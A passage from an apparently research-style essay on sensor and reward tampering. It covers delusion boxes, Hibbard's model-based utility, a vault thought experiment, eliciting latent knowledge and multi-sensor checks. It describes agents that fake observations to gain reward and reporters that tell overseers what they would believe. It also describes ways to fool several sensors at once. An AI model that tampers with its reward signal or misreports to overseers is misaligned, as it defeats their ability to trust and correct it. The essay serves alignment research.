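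*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves a related result for an agent in a POMDP that knows what its actions do. Tampering is available in every state and always produces an observed reward of 1, while honest actions produce at most *r*_task, which is less than 1. Tampering therefore beats any honest action by at least 1 − *r*_task, however heavily the agent discounts the future. Because the agent can tamper at the next step whatever it does now, an honest action brings no future advantage to make up for the reward it gives up. In the vault example, taping the photograph over the lens earns 1.0 and guarding earns 0.9, so the gap is 0.1.

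Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't help if the goal is still a function of observations. Ring and Orseau describe an agent that gets a utility of 1 for reaching its goal, halved for each step of delay. If it needs three steps to fake the right observations and ten to produce them honestly, it gains by using the box whenever *P* exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or less than one per cent. An agent that gets utility for predicting its observations correctly will program the box to output something predictable.

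The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge. Its utility rises as it rules out hypotheses about its environment, and observations that it wrote itself rule out very few. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that it won't use the box consistently. But most designers want something more specific than knowledge, such as a diamond in a vault.

### Hibbard's model-based utility

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looks for a remedy that would work for ordinary goals, and begins with the example of his dogs. He can't see them but is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he thinks they are resting. He wants them to be happy, and judges whether they are by consulting his mental picture of the house, built from past observations. He would avoid any delusion that made this picture wrong.

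His proposal turns this into a calculation with two steps. The first is to infer a model of the environment from the history *h*. Hibbard chooses the single program *q* with the largest value of

*P*(*h* | *q*) · *ρ*(*q*).

Here *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the program would produce the observations in *h*, given the actions, and *ρ*(*q*) is a prior probability that halves with each extra bit of program length. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A longer program has to give the sequence a higher probability to replace this one.

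The second step is to compute the utility, the number the agent maximises, from what the chosen model implies about hidden states. Let *z* be one possible history of the model's internal states. Then

*u*(*h*) = Σ_z *P*(*z* | *h*, model) · *u*(*h*, *z*).

This is the average that Kaelbling and colleagues use, with whole hidden histories in place of single states. Without the actions in *h*, the model would have no record that the agent had switched on a delusion box, and no basis for discounting the box's output.

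A difficulty is that the designer has to write *u*(*h*, *z*) before the model exists. Hibbard suggests writing a specification, such as a description or a set of pictures, and having an algorithm match it to some structure in the learned model. The agent spends an initial period learning, then switches to its real utility function.

The same kind of averaging appears in current work on detector errors that don't come from tampering. A *reward machine* represents a task as a set of stages, such as fetching coffee and then delivering it, and gives a reward when the agent moves from one stage to the next. An agent with noisy detectors can't be sure which stage it has reached, so the method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) keeps a probability for each stage and gives the expected reward.

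In the simpler of Hibbard's two examples, the world contains a hidden variable *s* that is either true or false. It takes a new random value every fourth step and keeps it in between. The agent's observation normally equals *s*, but the agent can override it and see whatever it chooses. At each step, the agent guesses what *s* will be at the next step. The utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

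With a clear view, the agent guesses right on three steps out of four and has a 50% chance of guessing right on the other, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always overrides its observation, it can't see *s*, and its average utility drops to 0.5. It therefore has no motive to delude itself permanently. An observation-based version of the utility, which Hibbard doesn't work out, would compare the guess with the observation instead of with *s*. The agent could then set every observation to match its guess and score 1 at each step.

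The agent can learn to distinguish *s* from the observation. When it overrides the observation for a step or two and then stops, the observation usually returns to its old value, so something other than the observation must have stored that value.

But the utility doesn't penalise tampering as such. The agent needs only one clear observation of *s* after each random change, so it could delude itself on the other three steps without losing utility. Hibbard acknowledges the extreme case of a deterministic world, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and gains nothing by continuing to observe.

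Hibbard acknowledges other limits. He gives two examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents. No known algorithm finds the best program, so a real agent would have to use an approximation. The specification may match nothing in the learned model, and a designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write one. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the model-based answer to self-delusion but treats self-delusion as separate from the risk that an agent might corrupt the source from which it learns human values.

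*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) adds that the agent needs an accurate model. Hibbard doesn't count this heavily against the proposal, because an agent with an inaccurate model will have worse and simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair reply for a model that is wrong about everyday objects. It is less reassuring for a model that is right about nearly everything but wrong about one way of interfering with a camera, because that error may cause no trouble until an agent finds a use for it.

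In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) later extended AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function over histories and proved that an optimal policy exists. They say their framework covers earlier suggestions, including Hibbard's. An agent of this general kind is therefore well defined, but the designer must still work out which utility function would pick out the diamond.

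### The vault under both rewards

Hibbard's agent earns utility for guessing correctly, but the vault's designer wants the diamond to be there whether or not anyone guesses that it is. A belief-based reward for the vault is therefore the probability, according to some model, that the diamond is in the vault at the end. We first assume that this model is correct and, in particular, gives a taped camera no weight as evidence.

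If the agent guards the vault, the camera settles the question. With probability 0.9 it shows a diamond, and the belief-based reward is 1. With probability 0.1 it shows an empty vault, and the reward is 0. The average is 0.9. If the agent tapes the photograph over the lens, the camera is certain to show a diamond, and Bayes' rule gives

*P*(diamond | picture) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5.

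The picture tells the model nothing, so the reward is 0.5 and guarding is better.

These numbers match those for the intended reward because, if a model is correct, the average of its probabilities after seeing new evidence equals its probability beforehand. An agent can therefore raise the expected reward by making the diamond safer, but not by choosing what the camera sees.

For the same reason, a clear lens earns the agent no reward in itself. If taping the lens left the diamond exactly as safe as guarding did, both actions would earn 0.9, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. Hibbard's general explanation is that agents avoid delusion because they need to sharpen their probabilities. That is right for his examples, where the utility function rewards correct guesses, but in the vault a clear view helps only if the agent has a later decision to make, such as whether to raise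 the alarm.

Now suppose that the model which computes the reward treats the camera as accurate whether or not anything covers the lens. According to this model, the camera never shows a diamond when the diamond is gone. After taping, Bayes' rule gives

(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1,

and the motive to tamper is back.

| Reward | Guarding | Taping |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Observation-based | 0.9 | 1.0 |
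| Belief-based, model knows that the photograph makes the camera uninformative | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Belief-based, model ignores the photograph | 0.9 | 1.0 |

An agent that learns by trial and error will discover the last entry just as it would discover the reward for fooling the camera directly. An agent that plans ahead with the flawed model may take longer. Before it has tried the photograph, it predicts that the camera will show a diamond only half the time after taping, so it expects a reward of 0.5 and guards. But if it does tape the lens a few times, it sees a diamond every time. If its learned model can't attribute this to the photograph, the model will come to predict that taping keeps diamonds in vaults, and the agent will then plan to tape.

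The model doesn't have to be perfect. Let *p* be the probability it gives to a taped camera showing a diamond when the diamond is gone. The true value is 1. After taping, the belief-based reward is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*p*), or 1/(1 + *p*), which is less than 0.9 whenever *p* is greater than 1/9. A model that gives the photograph a 12 per cent chance of fooling the camera is accurate enough to remove the motive to tamper in this example. But an agent with many ways of interfering with the camera needs only one that works and that the model gives less than a 1 in 9 chance of working.

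### What a causal diagram can rule out

A table works for comparing two actions, but real agents have far too many to compare one by one. Everitt and colleagues therefore use *causal influence diagrams*, which can sometimes rule out a motive without any numbers. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond nodes are the quantities it maximises, and round nodes are everything else. A solid arrow from *X* to *Y* means that *X* may affect *Y*. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

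An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. In a diagram, influencing *X* can be an instrumental goal only if *X* lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. *MONA* (2025) applies the same criterion to a training method that optimises each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. That method's diagram has no path from the action to later rewards, so the agent has no incentive to control later states, unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

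Under this criterion, the lack of a path rules out an instrumental goal, whatever the numbers are, but a path does not guarantee one, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. For example, a reward function could take the picture as input and return 1 for every picture, so nobody would gain by changing it.

To represent sensor tampering, Everitt and colleagues add a variable Θᴼ for the relation between the task-relevant features of the world and the sensor reading. In the vault, its value would be "clear" or "taped". The agent's action can change it, so the diagram contains the path

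*A*₁ → Θᴼ₂ → *O*₂ → *R*₂,

which runs from the action to the state of the lens, then to the picture, then to the reward. The designer would like the agent to earn its reward along a different path, on which the action affects the diamond and the diamond affects the picture. Claim 6 in their paper is that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs of its reward function. The "may" is there because a path allows a motive without proving one.

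An agent has some reason not to cover the camera that feeds the reward function if it sees through the same camera. Covering the lens would blind the agent, and it may need the picture to decide what to do next. Everitt and colleagues note that this reason disappears when the agent and the reward function have separate sensors.

In their world of rocks and diamonds, the path does give the agent a motive to tamper. The agent sees only four squares at a time. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to one of these squares, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes follow the agent around, like pictures taped to its camera lens. Since the reward counts only the diamonds in view, the agent earns the most by filling all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal.

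Claim 7 gives a solution in principle. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is a reward function over the full history that avoids the tampering problem. The reward function can compare the recorded actions with the policy and give reward only if they match. In the grid, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, then steps to the right, then stops, but not one that goes off to collect fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues take the idea from Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), who argue similarly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a suitable reward function exists as long as acceptable behaviour is possible.

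This is close to useless as a practical method, as Everitt and colleagues admit. Anyone who can write such a reward function already knows the right sequence of moves and might as well program the agent to make them. In the simplified vault, the designer could assign a reward of 1 to guarding and 0 to taping, because there are only two actions and it is obvious which is better. In the original thought experiment, where people can't understand many of the plans, nobody could list the acceptable ones. The designer wants a reward function that detects when the task is done and leaves the agent to work out how to do it.

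A belief-based reward might remove the motive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's proposal for such a reward, with two conditions. The reward function has to interpret the agent's belief state correctly, or the agent can game it by getting into belief states that the function misinterprets. The belief state also has to represent progress on the task, which it can do only if the observations sometimes reveal that progress.

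The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because training a model to predict observations rewards it for tracking something hidden only if that thing could affect a later observation. The grid meets this condition. The agent's view is clear at the start, and if the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all the fakes vanish and its view is clear again. The model will then predict badly unless it has kept track of the real diamonds. The vault fails the condition if the photograph never comes off, because no later picture depends on the diamond. A model could then lose track of the diamond and predict the pictures just as well.

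The diagram can't settle whether belief-based rewards remove the motive for sensor tampering. In the combined diagram at the end of the paper, the belief state depends on the observation and the observation depends on Θᴼ, so there is still a path from the action through the state of the lens to the reward:

*A* → Θᴼ → *O* → *B* → *R*.

The two belief-based rows of the vault table show that whether the agent gains anything along this path depends on how the model updates. The diagrams do help with the separate question of whether the agent has a motive to alter the model itself, which depends on how the agent plans for changes to the model.

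Removing the motive may also not be enough to change what a trained agent does. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studied agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents received an internal signal that their needs were satisfied, with a provable cap on how much they could collect from it. Solving the task was optimal at every setting the researchers checked, but in both tasks the agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved. A modest penalty for resetting the signal was enough to get the agents to solve the task. The signal wasn't a belief-based reward, so the result doesn't refute Hibbard, but it shows that an argument about optimal behaviour can fail to predict what training produces.

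### The argument as four premises

Together, the conditions in Hibbard's work and in that of Everitt and colleagues suggest an argument that neither states in quite this form. It concludes that corrupting a sensor brings no extra reward, because each action receives, on average, the reward appropriate to its effect on the world. The argument needs four premises.

1. The readout picks out the intended variable. The essay *Stable Pointers to Value II* explains why one might hope for this. Suppose a system learns to recognise successful bridge-building from examples. If it classifies camera images, a video of a bridge played in front of the camera may fool it. If it classifies the states of a world model, it can reject a trick it has never met before, because the plan doesn't involve building a bridge. The essay also warns that the system may have learned to recognise whatever people labelled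 as bridge-building, which fits the examples at least as well.

2. The evidence can separate tampering from success. In the vault, the picture is the same in both cases and only the record of the taping tells them apart. If the photograph got onto the lens in a way that left no trace in the history, the belief state would be the same as after a successful night's guarding.

3. These relations stay stable. The readings have to go on depending on the world in the way the model assumes, or the model has to keep up with the changes. The readout also has to go on fitting the model, since a readout that suits one version of the model may misread the next.

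4. The model is accurate where the optimiser goes. The optimiser is whatever searches for high reward, whether a training algorithm or a planner. A model may predict ordinary footage of the vault almost perfectly and still give a taped camera less than a one-in-nine chance of showing a diamond that has gone. With the numbers used here, that single error is enough to make taping the better-paid action.

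## Whether the latent variable is the one the designer meant

Training adjusts a world model to predict sensor readings well, so it can produce any internal variable that improves those predictions. In ordinary footage of the vault, "the diamond is present" and "the camera will show a diamond" are true on exactly the same nights, so a model can use either to predict the footage. A belief-based reward removes the motive to tamper with the camera only if its readout uses the variable for the diamond.

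### Two models of the same footage

Suppose the designer collects 100 nights of footage while the agent guards the vault and the lens stays clear. The camera shows a diamond on 90 mornings and an empty vault on 10. Here are two invented models that fit this record.

The *diamond model* has a hidden variable for the stone's location. Guarding keeps the stone in the vault with probability 0.9, and a clear camera shows a diamond exactly when the stone is there. If a photograph covers the lens, it determines the camera's picture, which then provides no information about the stone.

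The *picture model* has a hidden variable for whether the view in front of the lens looks like a diamond. Guarding preserves that view with probability 0.9, and the camera always shows it. A photograph over the lens makes the view look like a diamond.

Both models give the 100 nights the same probability, 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, so no statistical test on this footage can distinguish them. If the reward is the probability that each model gives to its own variable at the end, guarding earns 0.9 on average under both models. Taping earns 0.5 under the diamond model and 1 under the picture model.

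Both models correctly predict that the camera will certainly show a diamond after taping. A reader commenting on the essay *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, which argues against rewarding single camera images, notes that a reward based on the agent's internal model splits the designer's task into building an accurate model and identifying the good states within it. The picture model is accurate, but it does not identify the good states.

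The designer can learn more by intervening. Suppose a technician tapes the photograph over the lens, sometimes takes the diamond away by hand, and then peels off the tape. The diamond model can predict from the record of what the technician did whether the vault will be empty. The picture model's variable has the same value whether or not there is a diamond behind the photograph, so the model can't predict what the camera will show when the tape comes off. A few such trials would be strong evidence against the picture model.

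The taping trials would not settle which variable the readout uses. A larger model could contain one variable for the diamond and another for the camera's view, and predict every trial correctly, while the readout still used the one for the view. To rule that out, the designer needs labelled cases in which the camera shows a diamond and the technician knows that the diamond is gone. Even then, a readout would pass if it reported whether the camera would show a diamond with the tape peeled off. Its answer would be right in every taping trial but wrong when a glass replica is on the pedestal. Interventions can distinguish the intended variable only from rivals that give a different answer under those interventions, and the designer has to think of the rivals first.

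### Goals in the environment

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates the general problem with an agent that should put an apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video feed, and a person sends it a reward signal by pressing a button when they see an apricot. A capable agent could get the same signal by making a fake apricot, taking control of the button, or interfering with the channel between the button and itself.

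The entry turns this into a toy problem. Variables *E*₁ to *E*ₙ describe the environment, and *E*₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. In the first phase of training, the designer restricts the agent's actions, for example by clipping the numbers it outputs to the range from 0 to 0.5. Within that range the agent can affect only *E*₁ to *E*ₘ. The other variables stay at zero, and the reward equals *E*₁ as long as they do. Then the designer lifts the restriction. Some nonzero values of the other variables now produce reward more easily, without an apricot. An agent trained with a standard learning algorithm would probably make apricots in the first phase and switch to the easier methods in the second.

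The designer wants an agent that keeps pursuing *E*₁. Arbital adds two requirements that rule out trivial solutions. The agent has to use its wider range of actions to get better at producing apricots, so the designer can't stop its learning after the first phase. The agent must also be able to make every sensor unreliable, because otherwise it could pass the test by optimising the reading of one sensor that always stays reliable. The 100 nights of vault footage correspond to the restricted phase, in which reward and goal coincide.

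One of the two approaches Arbital discusses is to treat the goal as a hidden cause of the sense data. The designer would assume that the environment has the structure of a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend directly on which. The designer would then identify *E*₁ while the agent is passive and build an agent that goes on optimising it. The entry sets this as a target but doesn't supply an algorithm.

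The other approach is to train the agent not to tamper. The designer repeatedly widens the agent's range of actions, each time opening a new way to get reward without apricots. At first an extra signal marks these rewards as fake. Later the designer switches it off and checks whether the agent still avoids new fakes. This is easier to try, but in a remark on the page, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that it solves the underlying problem, because the agent may learn only to avoid interfering with its own reward. He would have more confidence in an agent that had identified the apricot as its goal to handle tampering by somebody else.

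### Factor indeterminacy

Psychometricians met a related problem, known as *factor indeterminacy*, in the 1920s. Charles Spearman had explained the correlations among tests of scholastic ability by a common factor, *g*, or general intelligence. Wilson, reviewing Spearman's 1927 book, pointed out that more than one variable could serve as *g*. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) gives the history of the problem and a modern treatment of the mathematics.

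In the reflective model described earlier, each test score is *x* = *λξ* + *e*. The scores and the factor *ξ* are all scaled to have variance 1, so the *loading* *λ* is the correlation between a test and the factor. Even if the investigator has unlimited data and knows every loading exactly, three tests give only three scores per person from which to work out four unknowns, the factor and one error term per test.

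Let *ξ̂* be the best linear estimate of the factor from the scores, and let *ρ*² be the share of the factor's variance that the scores determine. The factor is then

*ξ*′ = *ξ̂* + *τ*,

where *τ* is a remainder with variance 1 − *ρ*² that is uncorrelated with every score. Now reverse the sign of the remainder:

*ξ*″ = *ξ̂* − *τ*.

This variable also has variance 1, and it has the same correlation with every test, so it fits the model equally well. The correlation between the two factors is

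*ρ*² − (1 − *ρ*²) = 2*ρ*² − 1,

and no two admissible factors can have a lower one. Psychometricians call this minimum the Guttman criterion, after Louis Guttman.

When *p* tests measure one factor with the same loading and have independent errors, the formula for *ρ*² simplifies to

*ρ*² = *pλ*² / (*pλ*² + 1 − *λ*²).

Loadings of 0.7 are respectable in psychology. With three tests at that loading, the squared correlation between the latent variable and its best estimate is 1.47/1.98, or about 0.74, and the minimum correlation between two variables that both fit the model is about 0.48. Two variables could therefore each correlate 0.7 with every test and 0.86 with the best estimate, yet share less than a quarter of their variance.

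| Number of tests | Loading of each | Share determined, *ρ*² | Lowest correlation between two admissible factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Psychometricians disagree about how much this indeterminacy matters. According to Peeters, the statistician Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that it is ordinary uncertainty about the factor's value given the scores, and that reporting a probability distribution for that value deals with it. Peeters agrees that investigators should report the uncertainty but denies that this solves the problem. The best estimate still varies less than the factor is supposed to, and the loadings still don't determine what the factor means. *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (2016) treats the model as a precise case of the familiar scientific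 problem that the same evidence can support different theories. It adds that standard practice, often built into statistical software, ignores the hardest kinds of uncertainty.

A belief-based reward handles uncertainty as Bartholomew does, by averaging over probabilities. This correctly accounts for the model's uncertainty about whether the diamond is in the vault, but not for the designer's uncertainty about whether the variable being averaged represents the diamond.

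Peeters applies the result to machine learning, though not to reward functions. The factor model is a simple relative of the *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses data into a few latent variables and reconstructs the data from them. In a variational autoencoder, some latent variables can end up with the same distribution whether or not the data are taken into account, so the data provide no information about them. Peeters argues that this "posterior collapse" is the same problem as factor indeterminacy. Stacking layers of latent variables makes it worse, because each higher layer has fewer indicators below it.

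Peeters also proves that indeterminacy vanishes as the number of indicators grows without limit, provided that each factor keeps a fixed share of them and their strength doesn't fade to zero. The proof is for a linear model with a known number of factors, whereas a learned world model is usually nonlinear and tracks a world that changes over time. If a similar result holds for such a model, a camera's millions of pixels would determine whatever they have in common. Their light all comes through one lens, so their common cause is the view in front of it, which a photograph can supply as well as a diamond can. More pixels would determine the picture model's variable more exactly. An indicator that depends on the diamond by another route, such as a scale under the pedestal, would do more to distinguish the diamond from a photograph of it.

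The minimum correlation also depends on the population that supplied the data. Two variables may correlate at 0.98 over ordinary nights and still disagree whenever the photograph is on the lens, and an agent that gets more reward on those nights will make them common.

### Matching a description to the model

Hibbard would find the intended variable by matching a specification to the learned model. Chess doesn't need this step because the designer knows the environment completely and can define the utility function directly on it. In the physical world, the designer knows that there are people, buildings and diamonds, but not how a model will represent them.

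In his other worked example, the match succeeds. The environment has three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, and the agent can observe only *s* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. With probability 0.99, *s* becomes true if exactly one of the previous *r* and *v* was true, and false otherwise. The observations therefore usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps. The two observed variables have only four combinations of values, too few to distinguish all seven steps, so the shortest model that explains the observations contains a third variable that behaves like *r*.

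The utility function, written before the agent has learned anything, returns 1 whenever the agent's guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed". In the learned model, only *r* fits that description.

The phrase works because this world has exactly one unobserved variable. Hibbard acknowledges that in other worlds a specification might match several variables, and that the match may change as the agent learns. For realistic cases he imagines richer specifications: an agent that should keep John Smith healthy might get his name and address, a physical description and some pictures. Hibbard assumes that methods for recognising people and objects will do the matching, but does not describe how.

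The most natural specification for the vault is a set of diamond pictures, but the picture model's variable matches those at least as well as the diamond model's does. A verbal specification avoids pictures, but an algorithm still has to learn which internal variable the word "diamond" refers to. If it learns this from people's descriptions of what they see, it may pick the variable that predicts those descriptions.

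### What the model represents and what a person would conclude

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, the source of the vault thought experiment, addresses this last difficulty. Christiano and colleagues assume that a predictor can hardly foresee the result of a camera trick without representing the trick internally. They add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train this learned readout on cases simple enough that they are confident of the answers, hoping it will also answer correctly in harder cases.

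To see how this could fail, they assume that the predictor and the person reason with different Bayesian networks. The predictor's network might record what occupies each point in space. The person's might have a single variable for the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports which of the person's categories its location falls under.

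Another possible reporter, the *human simulator*, uses only the video and the list of actions to compute what a person who saw them would conclude. On the training cases, where people can tell what happened, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same loss. If a person mislabels a case, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets the lower loss. When a plan fools people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe. A reward based on the human simulator's answers therefore brings back the incentive to tamper, even though the readout is attached to a model that represents the theft.

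Better training data can rule out some reporters that imitate an observer, but not all of them. Suppose one person operates the vault and tries to fool another. An operator who has exploited one of a hundred software vulnerabilities can label the case correctly, while an observer who thinks of only three others will get it wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer loses accuracy. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred would still match the labels, and it would miss an attack that depends on physics nobody knows.

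Christiano and colleagues then suppose that AI assistants help people learn the missing physics. They object that training a network to predict may uncover facts far more efficiently than any process of explanation that people can follow, so the predictor could still use physics that people haven't learned. If people instead adopted whatever model predicted best, that model might have no variable for diamonds, and people would have no obvious way to label anything except the pictures.

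These arguments show that the data may fail to separate the two reporters. They don't show that training would produce the human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe a possible case in which it fails, because they want methods that will still work for systems much more capable than people. A designer with a less capable system might reasonably accept a lower standard.

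### Replies to the problem

Even if data alone can't separate the reporters, training might favour the direct translator for other reasons. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas among 197 proposals from a contest held soon after the report, and gives a counterexample to each idea.

Training could penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. For example, a robber might steal the diamond while raising a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the next, and so on, until in the tenth it goes up between two camera frames. The theft barely changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator's answer should hardly change, but the human simulator's answer flips from "gone" to "safe". This fails for a predictor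 that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes the state only slightly but greatly changes what it represents, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

Abram Demski's proposal most resembles the technician's trials in the vault, but it intervenes on the predictor instead of the world. The test is to make the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that switches the reporter's answer from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone", rerun the rest of the computation, and have a person judge whether the reporter's other answers now make sense together. A reporter that reads the true variable should pass, because everything that depends on the diamond will change with it.

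The Alignment Research Center replies with a reporter that monitors one fixed part of the predictor for signs of interference. If it finds none, it simulates a person answering questions. If it finds some, it treats the change as a code specifying a hypothetical situation and simulates a person answering questions about that situation. The smallest change that switches the answer is then a change to the code, and all the answers that follow are plausible. Interventions can identify the variable only if the designer has some assurance about where in the predictor the relevant variables are, and the Center doubts that this assurance is available in general.

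Other proposals involve training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. For a simple enough predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small update. This could fail if a predictor acquires a fundamentally different method of predicting. Even if the new method has little influence at first, the reporter needs an entirely new component to translate it, and simulating a person might be easier.

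Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating the predictor's variables. Nobody has measured this for a predictor as capable as the one in the thought experiment, and the Center itself describes some of the assumptions as additional pessimistic assumptions. The proposals could work in many ordinary cases even if they don't meet the contest's standard.

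### Work on elicitation in 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem with causal influence diagrams, which Everitt and colleagues use to analyse tampering. The diagrams describe both the training environment and the agent's subjective representation of the world, so the paper can define exactly which variables are hidden from the person asking and what it means for an agent to report its beliefs honestly. The natural failure it identifies is an agent that generalises by giving the answers people would evaluate as true. This is the same failure as the human simulator, but the paper does not assume that the agent contains a Bayesian network.

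*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a practical method that trains a language model on answers judged under oversight of varying quality and tells the model which quality applies. The designer then asks the trained model for the behaviour that suits an ideal evaluator. The prize results had considered a similar idea, in which each answer is labelled with a number for how careful the evaluator was, and the designer later asks for an answer with a very large number. The worry was that a model might learn how the training data came about, treat a number that process could never have produced as an accident, and answer accordingly.

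The same paper cites evidence that the knowledge to be elicited is often present in the model. Earlier studies found that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find, without labels, directions in a network's internal activations that carry information about truth. These findings support the assumption that the predictor represents more than its outputs reveal, but they do not show whether a trained readout will use that information in cases that fool its trainers.

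*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares what language models say with what they do. It infers a latent belief from many of a model's responses to the same case, as a psychometrician infers a factor from several tests, and then checks how well one directly stated probability can replace the other responses. For the best models, that one answer recovers over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the full inferred belief. For weak models it is a much poorer summary. This is good evidence that a capable model's stated probabilities and its other responses have a common source. But the model's statements and choices would agree just as well if both followed what a person would conclude.

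*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test that asks a model for a probability, asks it in a separate conversation to choose an action, and compares both with the true state, which the model never sees. If the stated probability is the belief behind the choice, then the action should add nothing to a prediction of the true state once the probability is known. In the vault, a system might report a 90 per cent chance that the diamond is safe but call the police mainly on the nights when it is gone. The designer would then know that the system's reports leave out information that its actions carry. The test needs a record of where the diamond was, so it can expose a bad readout on staged thefts but not on a theft that nobody has discovered.

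## Whether several sensors can expose tampering

The vault's only camera records the same image whether the diamond is on its pedestal or a photograph of it covers the lens. The argument for belief-based rewards depends on evidence that distinguishes these cases, and a second instrument might supply it. If a thief takes the diamond while the photograph covers the lens, a scale under the pedestal reads zero, which contradicts the camera image. But an agent that can reach the camera may also be able to reach the scale, so the value of extra sensors depends on whether a single cause can falsify all their readings.

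### Convergent and discriminant validity

Scores on two questionnaires can correlate because both measure the same trait, or because some people tick "agree" on any questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a design that helps distinguish these explanations. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulate the correlations between all the measures. *Convergent validity* requires measures of the same trait by different methods to correlate. *Discriminant validity* requires measures of different traits not to correlate too strongly. In particular, one trait measured by two methods should show a higher correlation than two traits measured by one method. If it doesn't, the scores depend more on the method than on the trait.

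Campbell and Fiske wrote about psychological tests, but their design can also be applied to a vault. Suppose the vault has separate pedestals for a diamond and a ruby. Each gem is there on half of all mornings, independently of the other. One camera films both pedestals, and each pedestal has its own scale. The scales are always right, and the camera is right except on nights when the agent covers the lens with a photograph of both gems.

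| Pair of readings | Correlation if the agent never tapes the lens | If it tapes on half the nights | If it tapes on 80% of nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gem, camera and scale | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Different gems, both by camera | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Different gems, both by scale | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Different gems, camera and scale | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gems come and go independently, so any correlation between the camera's two readings must come from the camera. When the agent tapes the lens on 80 per cent of nights, this correlation is larger than the one between the camera's and the scale's readings of the same gem, so the camera fails Campbell and Fiske's test. The designer can discover this without knowing which nights the agent taped the lens.

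The design fails against an agent that fools both the camera and the scale about one gem. Suppose the agent puts a glass replica of the right weight on the diamond's pedestal on some of the nights when the diamond is gone. The camera and scale readings then agree perfectly for each gem, and the readings for the two gems stay uncorrelated. The matrix looks ideal, even though neither instrument can distinguish the diamond from the replica.

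### Three sensors with a shared cause of error

Latent variable models state the requirement more exactly. They usually assume *local independence*, which means that the indicators are related only through the construct. Once the construct *ξ* has a fixed value, one indicator carries no information about another:

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ | *ξ*) = *P*(*x*₁ | *ξ*) · *P*(*x*₂ | *ξ*) · *P*(*x*₃ | *ξ*).

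In the reflective model *x* = *λξ* + *e*, this makes the errors *e* of different indicators uncorrelated. If a room stays at 20 degrees and one of its thermometers reads half a degree high, that shouldn't change what we expect the others to read.

Suppose the vault has a camera, a scale and an X-ray detector. Each reports a diamond 95 per cent of the time when the diamond is there, and 5 per cent of the time when it is gone. The *likelihood ratio* of a report is its probability if the diamond is there divided by its probability if the diamond is gone. For one positive report it is 0.95/0.05, or 19. If local independence holds, the ratios multiply, so three positive reports have a combined ratio of 19³ = 6,859. Someone who started at even odds should be 99.99 per cent sure that the diamond is there.

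Now suppose that in 1 per cent of the cases where the diamond is gone, tampering has set all three sensors to positive. The likelihood ratio becomes

0.95³ / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³) ≈ 0.857 / 0.0101 ≈ 85.

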